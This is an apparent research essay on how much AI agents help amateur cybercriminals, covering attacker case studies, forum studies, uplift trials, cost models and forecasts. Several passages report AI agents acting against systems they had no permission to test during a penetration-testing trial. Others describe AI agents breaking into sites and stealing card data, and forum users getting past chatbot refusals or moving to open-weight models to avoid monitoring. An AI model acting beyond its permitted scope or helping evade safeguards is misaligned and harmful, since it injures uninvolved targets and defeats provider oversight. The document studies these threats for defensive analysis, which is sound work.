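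The first report treated BabidiGhost as a beginner who got his agent software from a skilled group called BlackHatSect0r. The second lists BlackHatSect0r as one of his own brands and describes at least 15 rented servers he ran, some with copies of the agent. He may have borrowed a better-known name, or he may have been closer to the software's builders than SOCRadar first thought. He was probably an amateur at breaking into computers, judging by his orders, but one with some practice in running servers.

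### Two cases from older kinds of abuse

Some people have used AI for denial-of-service attacks and social media fraud, which they could also have bought ready-made. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes a person who got a model to write denial-of-service tools, and whose prompts suggest a weak understanding of programming. A few years earlier, that person would have had to buy code, like the booter operator who paid $40 for his website. With AI, people with no more skill than the usual customers of these services can at least try to supply them.

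In the other case, a Russian-speaking fraudster whom the security company Trend Micro calls bandcampro spent five years running a Telegram channel for American supporters of Donald Trump. In September 2025 he began using Google's Gemini to write posts, set up servers and run a chatbot for a cryptocurrency fraud. The channel had about 17,000 subscribers, many of whom he had presumably gained before he automated it. Gemini therefore took over much of his work, but he did not need it to find him an audience, which most operators of social bots lack.

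### Agent frameworks as the new kits

Cairn is an agent framework, packaged software that connects language models to tools and divides a long task among several agents. The user installs it, gives it access to a model and describes a goal. Like a ready-made phishing site, it is a kit, but it lets the model work out a new approach for each target instead of relying on fixed pages.

Most people who write frameworks don't appear to be criminals. Cairn's author, who uses the name le1xia0, wrote on X that the software was "not designed for hacking attacks". PentAGI, ARTEX and similar frameworks are for penetration testing, in which a company has someone try to break into its systems to find weaknesses. Publishing the code lets other testers use, check and improve it. But anyone can download it, and criminals have long adapted legitimate researchers' work.

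The people who run frameworks range from card thieves to suspected spies. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises companies on defending against attackers who use ARTEX and similar frameworks. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes a server from which someone used Cairn and another framework, Strix, to break into three payment processors and steal 737,793 card records. The security company Gambit found a similar case, which Ahmed (2026) describes in *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records*. The Reuters story, however, gives the number of companies in that case as 25.

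These two card thefts did far more measurable damage than anything confirmed for BabidiGhost, but it is unclear how skilled the thieves were. The two cases may overlap with each other and with the case of the card thief Fagerland watched, so adding their totals could count the same thefts twice.

A framework is not a complete kit, because it needs a model to work. Most users rent one from an AI company, which can see their requests and cut them off, much as the operator of a phishing service can close a customer's account. A user who runs an open-weight model on his own computer doesn't depend on such a company, but needs more powerful hardware. Both BabidiGhost and the Chinese-speaking hacker used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. BabidiGhost's provider revoked his access, but he was giving orders eleven days later.

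### What skilled attackers built for themselves

Google reported a more advanced operation in November 2026. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's researchers named exploit_agent. Its agents looked for weaknesses in widely used software, wrote the attack code and carried out the attacks, without a person directing any of the steps. The victims seem to have included French media, entertainment and education websites.

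Fagerland had already described break-ins that needed no human help after the first instructions. Google's case goes further because the system also did the research that comes before a break-in. BabidiGhost's agent relied on weaknesses that other people had published, sometimes years earlier. The operators of exploit_agent could attack soon after a software maker released a fix, before many users had installed it.

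This system's builders had to design it and combine several models, some of them running on local machines, so they were almost certainly not amateurs, though its next users might be. Google's researchers found a configuration file with instructions on where to enter the keys for automated attacks. The builders may have written these instructions for themselves, or an AI model may have written them, but they would also be useful to a customer. Google expects more attackers to adopt such frameworks, partly because of their "low barrier to entry".

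A lot of AI-written attack code doesn't work. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two weaknesses on October 21, people within days published hundreds of programs that supposedly exploited them. Most of the programs didn't work, and AI had probably written many of them. Amateurs may need an agent that tests its own work, because they can't discard the failures as quickly as an expert can.

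### Offenders who left their logs online

The published cases probably include too many beginners and too few people who use agents well, because careless offenders are more likely to be found. The cases also can't show how common either group is. The attacker in the OALABS case put his agents on a stranger's server, and BabidiGhost and the Cairn users left their own servers open. The Cisco Talos researchers also worked from records that criminals had exposed by accident, although Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these came from hackers of all skill levels.

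Carelessness does not prove low skill, either. Panwar's *AI agent driven offensive operation crypto wallet credential compromise* describes another Chinese-speaking attacker, whose entire home folder was open to the public. The attacker was running a fleet of commercial and free AI agents in two parallel campaigns, one against any vulnerable machine on the internet and the other against cryptocurrency businesses. CloudSEK, the company that found the folder, calls the operation industrialised.

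AI companies find offenders by examining their own customers' activity, so they can catch even people who keep their servers closed. But they see only what happens on their own models. A careful amateur who runs an open-weight model at home would appear in neither kind of record unless a victim traced the attack back to him.

The companies that publish these cases also have commercial reasons to publicise them. SOCRadar sells monitoring services, and its pages on BabidiGhost and the card thefts advertise AI agents that hunt for attackers. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the findings about automated attacks alongside a Google defence product. Such companies benefit when an agent seems to do nearly everything, and their titles often leave out the person who chose the targets and gave the orders.

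OALABS has a different interest. Its researchers use AI models in their security work and complain that unnecessary refusals get in the way, so they argue against making the models stricter. This could bias their view that attackers would switch to less restrictive models, but it gives them no obvious reason to understate the attacker's skill.

Outsiders rarely check accounts of these cases. The Fagerland case is the best confirmed of those described here because Reuters read the hacker's records itself and contacted the victims, but it is also the case where the hacker's skill is least certain. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group linked to China had used Claude Code for espionage, but it did not publish the technical traces other researchers would need to look for the same attackers. Independent researchers disputed the report for that reason, according to Check Point Research's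 *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026).

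## How much does AI help amateurs in general?

The published cases can't show how many people with little skill tried AI agents and failed, because failed attempts rarely interest security researchers. Evidence about amateurs in general has to include those failures, and it comes mainly from forum users' discussions of AI and from experiments that give AI to some people but not others.

### What forum users wrote about AI

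Hughes and colleagues searched their collection of forum posts for words such as "AI", "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept discussions that began in or after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. This left 97,895 threads up to December 10, 2025, each with an opening post and its replies.

The researchers selected 3,203 threads for close reading: 300 drawn at random, 300 from topics that a computer program had identified, and 2,603 that a language model picked as relevant to coding with AI. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random threads were needed because the model's selection alone made coding with AI look far more common than it was. The model also labelled 106 threads as describing someone who had overcome a barrier with AI, but its specific labels were almost always wrong, so the figure can't be used as a count of successful beginners.

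Until the end of 2025, people who could already program gained the most from AI. They asked chatbots about things they would otherwise have looked up. One had spent an hour trying ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Most such successes involved ordinary jobs and hobbies. Users warned that someone who couldn't program would not know which part of the code had failed or how to ask for a fix. Beginners in cybercrime got more help from the ready-made scripts that circulated on the forums than from chatbots.

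Many beginners were curious about "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers said had no safeguards and were made for crime. The forums were full of requests for free access, but the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had learned hacking from these products or built working tools with them. The apparent developers of one product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Beginners also wanted to belong to a group of hackers, which a chatbot could not offer.

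AI caught on most in search spam, social media bots and romance scams, where people had long produced content in bulk. Search spammers earn advertising money by filling websites with text that ranks highly in search results. As their income per page fell, they used language models to write more pages. They blamed the fall partly on Google's AI summaries and on people asking chatbots instead of searching. One romance scammer described using a cloned voice and, occasionally, a deepfake video call to win trust, but others complained that lonely people were turning to chatbots and that potential victims had become more suspicious.

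The researchers later extended the data to July 10, 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read 575 closely. If all the added threads date from those seven months, people started discussions mentioning AI about four times as often as before, but some of the added threads may be older. From January 2026, Claude became a normal coding tool on the forums, much as it did in the software industry. Newcomers still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it, and more people had projects that had become too tangled to maintain. Because so many people had the same help, it gave nobody much of an advantage. Many reported falling prices for software work.

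### Vibercrime and the stand-alone complex

Hughes and colleagues coined two terms for how far AI might change cybercrime. "Vibercrime", the smaller change, is named after "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in everyday language and pays little attention to the resulting code. In this scenario, experts work somewhat faster, and AI lowers the skill barrier enough to let in more beginners. These beginners flood the market with poor products that they don't understand and can't repair, but criminal businesses keep their present form.

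The larger change is the "stand-alone complex", named after the Japanese animated series *Ghost in the Shell*, in which agents do most of the work of a criminal business, so one person can do the work of a gang. Many such operations would then compete for the same hijacked computers, hosting and customers, which would limit how much each could earn.

The researchers see signs of both scenarios. Coding assistants have become routine, as in vibercrime, and the bot farms are an early form of the automation in the stand-alone complex. For beginners, however, the researchers found less change on the forums than even vibercrime assumes, because AI had not lowered the skill barrier much. BabidiGhost's case looks more like the stand-alone complex, except that he had to steer his agent almost constantly.

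### What the forums may miss

The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it misses closed groups, and people who have found a profitable method may keep it to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had really helped beginners, sellers would have advertised tools and users would have shared guides, as they did with earlier innovations. They found almost no such market for using AI to run booters or botnets.

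This argument works well for products that need a criminal seller, but less well for agents, which anyone can get directly from an AI company or download for free. In the same research, when people asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others usually told them to use the AI companies' own products. An agent can also answer many of the questions that a beginner would once have posted on a forum, so a quiet forum becomes weaker evidence as agents improve.

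The search terms were English words and product names, so the study may have missed some discussions in other languages. BabidiGhost wrote in French, and the most active Cairn user wrote in Chinese. The data also end before both of those cases, though not before the OALABS case.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI tools to speed them up but took 19 percent longer with them. So forum users may overstate their gains as well as hide them. The main finding has some independent support from a study by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, which Hughes and colleagues also cite. They examined 160 forum threads and found very little successful use of custom criminal AI products.

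### Experiments with and without AI

Controlled trials avoid these problems, but few exist for cyberattacks. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, and that trial was about biological weapons.

Outside researchers have since published at least three relevant trials. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest, which the research organisation RAND ran for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In that trial, people with different levels of skill attempted complete attacks on practice systems. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied reverse engineering, which means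 working out what a program does without its original code. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied experienced penetration testers, so it bears on amateurs only indirectly.

| | Participants | Task | AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157, including novices and technical users | Three attacks, each from start to finish | Chatbots of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Mostly no statistically significant gain |
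| Basque and colleagues | 24 novices and 24 experts | Understanding two unfamiliar programs | GPT-4o by default | Novices understood programs at twice the rate; experts gained almost nothing |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 testers in 20 matched pairs | Eight hours of testing a practice company network | Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.3 valid findings on average, against 5.6 without AI |

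In the RAND trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, half the participants could use AI. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack, apparently by giving them some basic skills and a reason to continue. The AI's refusals slowed some participants down.

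The trial was too small to rule out a considerable effect on novices. Suppose that 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and that 48 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second finished. The difference would be 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 21 points. That result would be compatible with no effect or with an effect twice as large as the one observed. For the easiest attack, "no significant uplift" is therefore weaker evidence against an effect than it sounds. The evidence is stronger for the harder attacks because almost everyone failed them.

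In the reverse-engineering study, novices with AI reached the level of experts, the opposite of what happened on the forums. In a conference summary, Basque attributes most of their gain to the model's explanations of what individual parts of a program did. The novices had a fixed task and needed to understand an existing program, while forum newcomers were often trying to build something and then had to find out why it didn't work. The difference in results probably has more to do with the task than with better AI, since the study's default model, listed as GPT-4o in the review *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), was already old when the study came out.

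Hacking contests provide larger samples but weaker comparisons, because teams choose whether to use AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot and less skilled ones did worse. However, the organiser, the training company Hack The Box, writes in its own briefing that AI can let beginners solve more challenges than they otherwise could, although they may be unable to check its answers.

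Data from a student contest also suggest that beginners can produce more without learning more. CyLab Security Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* (2026) found that new participants were better prepared than any earlier group in six years, but that returning students improved at nearly half the rate of those who returned before AI tools became widespread. CyLab Security Academy is an education platform, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, slower learning may not matter to someone who only wants to break into a website.

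Evidence about beginners working alone is even more limited. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a researcher with no hacking experience solved four of five challenges using an AI agent framework. However, the researcher was also a systems engineer, and one person's results can't establish an average effect.

### What the human adds to an agent

Yu and colleagues did not test amateurs, but they ran the same agent once without a human tester. It made 22 valid findings, almost four times the average for professionals working without AI. However, it did not get from the outer part of the network to the internal systems. Thirteen of the 20 testers with AI reached those systems, compared with three of the 20 without it.

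An amateur who only starts the agent should therefore expect something like its solo result, finding many weaknesses at the edge of the network but gaining little access beyond it. The testers intervened 1,131 times, about 57 times each, most often to tell the agent what to do next. One tester's agent had stalled on an application that the solo agent had also spent much of its run on. The tester sent it to a different application, and the agent got in.

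Some useful interventions took little expertise. One agent reported that it had run out of options, but its user told it to keep looking, and it eventually reached the internal systems. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. An amateur can tell an agent to keep looking. Choosing the more promising of two targets is harder, but an amateur who doesn't care which company he attacks can move on to the next one.

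Amateurs also have a harder time knowing what the agent has actually achieved. Expert reviewers rejected 25.5 percent of the findings submitted by testers with AI, because the evidence was missing or the finding repeated another. The implied rate for testers without AI was about 19 percent. The difference is modest, but these testers were experienced enough to question the agent's reports. The agents also acted against systems they had no permission to test. Fifteen of the 20 testers with AI took at least one such action, compared with two of those without it. An amateur's agent could therefore harm people its user never chose to target.

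### The same challenges, a few months later

RAND's researchers soon had reason to revise their conclusion. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), they gave the challenges from their trial to Claude Code, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models available in April. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that nearly all the human participants had failed to solve in eight hours with a chatbot. The total cost was less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and did little more than deal with processes that had stopped responding.

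This result comes closest to explaining how someone like BabidiGhost could succeed. A chatbot's user has to carry out its advice, notice errors and report back, while an agent does all of that itself. But the models had also improved since the trial, so the retest can't separate the benefit of better models from that of letting them act.

It also did not test novices. RAND's researchers concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now solve the challenges, but they gave the instructions themselves and knew a solution existed. The practice systems had no defenders to notice an attack and respond. Against a real company, a novice would not know whether the agent was close to success or making no progress.

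AISI's measurements also show rapid improvement. The institute estimates the longest task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, its estimate is 16 minutes under a tight limit on computing, which it says understates what the best models can do. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of how long this task length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. At the newer rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the earlier rate. AISI tested the models on their own, so the results indicate what an agent could do for an amateur but not what amateurs do with it.

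### Why attack counts don't isolate amateurs

If AI helped amateurs a great deal, the number of attacks should eventually rise. Cloudflare's count of denial-of-service attacks and the number of attacks claimed by ransomware groups both rose in 2025. Hughes and colleagues also cite Luu and Samuel, who found more abusive internet addresses and more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT's release. But none of these records includes the attacker's skill. A simple before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from other changes at the time, such as changes in cryptocurrency prices.

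Signs of AI use in an attack don't show that the attacker was an amateur either. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first case in which Google believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day, a weakness for which no fix yet exists. Google recognised the AI's work by its textbook style, its many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. An amateur using the same model could have produced code with the same features, but Google attributed this code to "prominent" criminals who were planning a large operation together. Most of the report's other examples involve groups linked to governments.

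Later in 2026, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said it was safe to assume that all attackers were using AI "in some capacity", according to Cybersecurity Dive. If he is right, evidence of AI use is almost no help in working out who carried out an attack.

Zero-day counts are an especially poor way to track amateurs. SOCRadar found that BabidiGhost's successful break-ins all relied on old problems, so a zero-day count would include none of them. A better measure would be the number of unconnected people who exploit well-known weaknesses. Researchers would have to tell those people apart, which is difficult when many use the same agent.

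### Rare, recent or out of sight?

The forum study and the cases conflict less than they seem to. The study shows how a large number of people fare with AI, the cases show how much a few people can do with it, and total harm depends on both. An agent can greatly increase how many attempts one offender makes, as BabidiGhost's did, so AI could cause many incidents even if it disappoints nearly everyone who tries it.

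Successful amateurs may therefore be rare. If one thread in 500 described a beginner's success, a random set of 575 threads would have about a one-in-three chance of containing none. The researchers chose most of their 2026 threads for relevance, which improves the odds of finding such a success if people wrote about it. But rarity alone does not explain why the challenges in the RAND trial were so hard for people in 2025 and so easy for an agent in April 2026.

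A recent jump in ability explains that much better, and it has the most direct evidence because RAND used the same challenges both times. But forum newcomers were still complaining in the first half of 2026, when such agents were already on sale. Some may have been using them badly or not at all. Many were also trying to sell programs, which have to keep working and attract customers, while a break-in has to work only once, on any one of thousands of targets. So agents could have made break-ins much easier without making it much easier to start a business.

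Successful amateurs may also be active outside the forums. Hughes and colleagues suggest that communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube, or that the real innovation is happening among people who experiment with AI rather than among traditional hackers. OALABS's attacker, BabidiGhost and the Cairn users were all discovered through servers, not forum posts. This fits the suggestion but can't confirm it, because some of them may have used forums too.

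For break-ins, the jump in ability probably explains most of the difference. The forums remain better evidence about money, and most of the apparent amateurs in the cases have no large confirmed income either. It is not yet known how many people have benefited from the jump. Repeating the RAND trial with novices using current agents would show whether they can do what the researchers did. If they could, and forum threads from the autumn of 2026 still contained few successes, the more likely explanation would be that successful amateurs are rare or have moved away from the forums.

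## What should be expected as agents get cheaper?

In RAND's retest, an agent solved every challenge for less than $20 in total, and the same ability will probably cost less next year. How people use cheaper agents depends partly on how closely the agents resemble the kits and services that amateurs bought before.

A phishing kit works the same way for every buyer, and once filters recognise its pages, the buyer has to wait for a new version. An agent examines each target for an approach that fits, and when an attempt fails, it can read the error message and try something else. It also answers its user's questions, which the seller's support staff used to do. One agent can write scam messages, break into a web shop and sort the stolen files, whereas a booter's customer who also wants passwords has to find another seller.

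Identical kits helped defenders in one way, because Microsoft could recognise BulletProofLink's pages wherever a customer put them online. An agent that writes new code for each target leaves fewer traces shared between attacks.

The sellers differ too. Criminals ran the booters and phishing services, but lawful companies sell most agents, or at least the models inside them, and can see what their customers ask for. They can't always tell what a customer intends, though, because legitimate security testers and criminals would make similar requests. *Inside Cairn* (2026), Fagerland's account of the open servers he found, mentions a considerable number that apparently belonged to such testers.

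Providers may also be able to monitor the use of a given ability for only a fairly short time. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several general tests. If hacking follows the same pattern, offenders could run models with today's best hacking abilities on their own computers in about a year.

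### Attacks that need work for each victim

In 2010 almost two billion people used the internet, many of them with hardly any protection, yet criminals seemed to harm only a small fraction each year. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, explained this by the cost of labour. Some attacks cost almost the same however many people they reach. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* gives the example of phishing, where sending ten million emails instead of five million adds next to nothing to the bill. Targeted attacks need work for each victim. In simplified form:

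mass attack: profit = people attacked × success rate × value per success − fixed cost

targeted attack: profit = people attacked × (success rate × value per success − work per person)

A mass attacker earns more by reaching more people, but a targeted attacker loses more that way unless the average person yields enough to cover the cost of attacking them. Herley concludes that targeted attackers have to choose victims worth far more than average, which is possible only if a few people hold most of the value and outsiders can see who they are.

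Suppose that 1,000 people have accounts, of which 990 are worth $100 each to a thief and ten are worth $20,000 each, and that every attack succeeds. If each attack takes $500 of work, only the ten rich accounts are worth more than the attack costs. The thief has to know which ones they are, because the average account is worth $299 and attacking everyone would lose money. If an agent cuts the cost to $50, every account becomes profitable to attack, and the thief no longer has to know which ones are valuable. The number of victims rises from ten to 1,000, while the amount stolen rises by about half, from $200,000 to $299,000.

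Labour limits mass scams as well. An email costs almost nothing to send, but each reply can lead to hours of correspondence, often with someone who will never pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, shows that when likely victims are rarer, a scammer can profitably pursue a much smaller share of them. An absurd opening story saves work because sceptical people don't answer it. A scammer whose agent handles the correspondence can tolerate replies from some sceptics, and could therefore tell a more believable story to people who would have ignored the absurd one.

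### The price of a break-in

The campaign that Fagerland watched in October 2026 allows a rough calculation. Claims Journal reports about $5,000 in model costs for more than 1,200 sites, or roughly $4 per attempt, and about one attempt in 12 succeeded. Such an attack pays if

success rate × value of a break-in > cost of an attempt

so a break-in had to be worth only about $50. A person who spent 23 hours on each site at $20 an hour would cost $460 per site, or about $5,500 per success.

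The figure for the person may be much too high, because 23 hours was the typical time for a successful break-in, and the time spent on failures is unknown. If the person gave up on each of the 11 failures after two hours, a success would take 45 hours and cost $900. Even if the failures took no time, a success would cost $460, nine times as much as with agents.

The $50 understates the full cost because it covers the models but not rented servers or the offender's time. It is also only the break-even value of a break-in. Nobody knows what these break-ins were worth, and some may have been worth nothing.

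Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. It falls 75-fold a year when the score is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The table applies these rates to the $50. The last column adds the cost of five hours of the offender's time, at $20 an hour, to sell the data or press the victim for money. The five hours are an invented figure.

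| Fall in model cost over a year | Model cost per break-in | With the offender's time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $150 |
| 4.7-fold | $11 | $111 |
| 13-fold | $4 | $104 |
| 75-fold | $1 | $101 |

A 13-fold fall in the model's price reduces the model cost by 92 percent but the total cost by only 31 percent, and a faster fall would make little further difference. Each break-in also takes five hours of the offender's time, so a hundred would take about three months of full-time work, and the offender's time would soon limit the number of break-ins. Someone who only wants to deface a website or read an ex-partner's messages doesn't need those five hours, and so benefits from nearly the whole fall in price.

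Hacking may not get cheaper at the same rate as solving the benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games. Even across these benchmarks, the yearly fall in cost ranged from about 7-fold for some games to 19-fold for some mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another. Websites also change, unlike benchmarks. If their owners repair the weaknesses that a cheap agent can find, offenders will need a newer, more expensive model to get the same results.

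Market prices are falling too, at least for businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's effective price fell 38 percent between August 1 and early September 2026, and Anthropic's fell 22 percent. But cheaper models do not make banks slower to block a payment or prevent hosting companies from closing accounts, and buyers of stolen data will still worry about being cheated.

### Expectations to the end of 2028

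The expectations in the table hold only if agents that can break into ordinary websites keep getting cheaper and remain available to anyone, and if safeguards do not improve much. High confidence means a probability of at least 80 percent, and moderate means 60 to 80 percent. These are judgements based on the historical record, not the output of a model.

| Expectation | Historical basis | Confidence | What would refute it |
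|---|---|---|---|
| More offenders, and more victims who each lose little | Booters gained many customers with little skill, who mostly attacked home users and game servers | High for offenders, moderate for victims | Repeated surveys of individuals and small firms find no rise in break-ins |
| More attacks for personal reasons | Booter customers attacked rivals in games, and Grok's users undressed women who were not famous | Moderate | Police and victim-support records show no growth in hacking by people the victim knows |
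| Income stays concentrated | A tenth of the sellers on anonymous markets took 80 percent of the revenue, and most LockBit affiliates may have earned nothing | High | Leaked or seized payment records show that most people who steal with agents make a steady profit |
| More incidents in which one success does grave harm | People who wanted to attack PlayStation cut off access to much of the web | Moderate | Break-ins with agents multiply, but amateurs cause no more major outages or leaks than in 2026 |
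| Lower returns per scam attempt | Spammers competed for the same recipients and had to pass the same filters | Moderate | Scammers contact many times more people and earn as much from each contact as before |
| Faster repair of well-maintained software | Mail providers blacklisted most new Cutwail machines within six hours | High | Serious flaws in widely used software stay open longer than in 2026 |

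The evidence on the number of victims is mixed so far. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 reported attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to November 17. AI did part of the attack work, rather than only helping a person prepare, in 16 percent of the 2025 cases and 45 percent of the 2026 cases. The database counts published reports, so greater interest from journalists and security companies could explain some of the rise. Only 57 of its 289 cases since 2023 have reports from two or more independent publishers.

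Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares Epoch AI and Ipsos polls from June and September 2026 and finds no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This counts against a sudden wave of victims, but three months is a short time, and polls miss small changes. If 10 percent of 1,000 people reported an incident in one poll and 12 percent of another 1,000 did in the next, the difference would be within the margin of error. Agents in the published cases also mostly attacked organisations, whose customers may not learn for months that someone has their data.

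The one-in-12 success rate is not a reliable predictor for personal attacks. An offender who wants money can try 12 sites and use the one that is vulnerable, but someone with a grudge wants a particular target. If that target is well protected, the tenth attempt may be no more likely to succeed than the first. Cheaper agents should therefore help people with grudges most against weakly protected targets, which probably include many private individuals and small clubs or shops.

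The expectation about income already has some support. Cisco Talos found that some users of AI ended up with limited tools they could hardly update or improve, while sophisticated criminals built highly effective platforms for break-ins. Break-ins are also worth less when they are cheap to carry out, and access to company networks had already become much cheaper by 2026. A newcomer who can only break in will have to sell access at these lower prices, while people with reliable partners can buy more access for the same money.

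Serious harm can become more common even if the typical break-in stays minor. Suppose one break-in in 1,000 does serious harm. The October campaign, with its hundred break-ins, would have had about a 10 percent chance of including such a case, while a hundred similar campaigns would include about ten. A shortage of computing power is unlikely to prevent this. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million advanced agents at once. If one in 10,000 of the lower number attacked websites around the clock, spending a day on each, they would try more than a million sites a year. Confidence that serious harm will become more common is only moderate, because the sites that are easiest to break into may rarely be ones that many other people depend on.

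AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) found that 92 percent of American adults encounter attempted scams at least once a month, and that 17 percent have lost money to one. A new scammer will therefore mostly write to people who already hear from other scammers. Herley has pointed out that independent attackers competing for the same victims reduce one another's returns. Victims' total losses can still grow, because new scammers may keep joining as long as the average return covers their costs, and agents lower those costs. More believable conversations could also postpone saturation.

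Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 serious software flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly number before Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and it can reveal the flaw to attackers. BabidiGhost broke in through old problems that the owners could have fixed. If careful organisations become harder to attack and neglected websites do not, amateurs will have another reason to target small victims.

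### Does the past still apply?

The older tools each did a limited job in a fixed way. The people who bought them kept their operations small largely because they had to supply labour and judgement that no seller offered. An agent can supply some of both. Claude Code suggested ransom amounts to the extortionist whom Anthropic caught in 2025. If agents can also negotiate with victims and find buyers, one person with little skill could run what used to take a gang. The obstacles that are the reason to expect concentrated income would then be gone.

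In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that language models will let criminals tailor attacks to each user. Finding a flaw used to take so much work that it was profitable mainly in products with millions of users. A model can find thousands of easy flaws in products that have only thousands of users each, so obscure software loses much of the protection it had when attackers weren't looking at it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in May 2025 that some of their attacks were still too expensive for wide use. If prices have since fallen at the average rate that Roodman and Bye found, the same performance would now cost about a fiftieth as much.

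No earlier tool became cheaper as quickly as agents have. A basic monthly booter subscription costs about as much in 2026 as it did ten years ago, and it still covers only denial-of-service attacks. Agent users get a more capable product every few months, often without paying more. A forecast based on booters could therefore badly misjudge the speed of change, even if it gets the direction right.

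The main reply is that cheap agents are available to everyone, and experienced criminals use them too. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) describes criminals who used an AI coding tool to speed up their attacks. Such people already know what to do once they are inside a network. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* argues that many technically possible attacks never happen because they would not pay. Hughes and colleagues accordingly expect "an intensification and scaling" of existing criminal services "rather than a rupture", although their data predate most of the agent cases of autumn 2026.

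This reply is convincing about income but not about the number of break-ins. A thief still needs a bank to let a payment through, a partner to trust him or a victim to give in, and an agent can't guarantee any of these. Breaking into a neglected server requires no one's cooperation, and no kit in the historical record could find a different way into each one. If an unskilled user's agent repeatedly turned break-ins into spendable money with hardly any help, that would be strong evidence that the economic limits were failing too. Neither OALABS's attacker nor BabidiGhost is known to have done that on a large scale.

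## Which measures carry over to AI agents?

Police could shut down a booter because its operator carried out the attacks for the customers. Most AI agents also depend on an operator, but that operator is a lawful company that can itself refuse a request, show a warning or close an account. PayPal and the spam shops' banks could also cut offenders off, but they handled only the payments, while a model provider runs the model that does the work. The main limit on a provider's power is that it can't do any of this when someone runs a model on their own computer.

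### Refusals as friction

Safeguards are a provider's measures against misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use and banning accounts. A refusal rarely stops determined people, who can keep trying or switch to another model, but it slows them down. Small obstacles did put off booter customers, since only about a tenth of vDOS's PayPal customers later paid in Bitcoin.

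Something similar seems to have happened with chatbots. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users had some early success getting around safeguards, but from late 2024 complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. The methods circulating in 2026 were more elaborate. Many users thought the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were less strict than American ones. The researchers, who are sceptical of most claims about AI and crime, consider this compelling evidence that safeguards slow beginners down. However, the evidence is of complaints rather than crimes, and someone with a working method has good reason to keep it off a public forum, where the provider could read it and block it.

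Another measure is the price of abusive images, which Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking to see how well safeguards work. In 2023 a forum seller charged $1 for a fake nude and $75 for 90 of them. Few people would pay that if an ordinary chatbot did the same for free. At the seller's bulk price, the 1.8 million sexualized images of women that Grok posted in nine days would have cost about $1.5 million. A rising price could mean that models had become harder to misuse, although competition and computing costs also affect it.

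Safeguards did much less to stop the break-ins of 2026, such as those by the OALABS attacker and BabidiGhost. One likely reason is that a request to undress someone in a photo is nearly always abusive, while a request to look for weaknesses in a website may come from its owner. The OALABS attacker met few refusals, mostly when he asked how to profit from stolen data, which left little doubt about his purpose.

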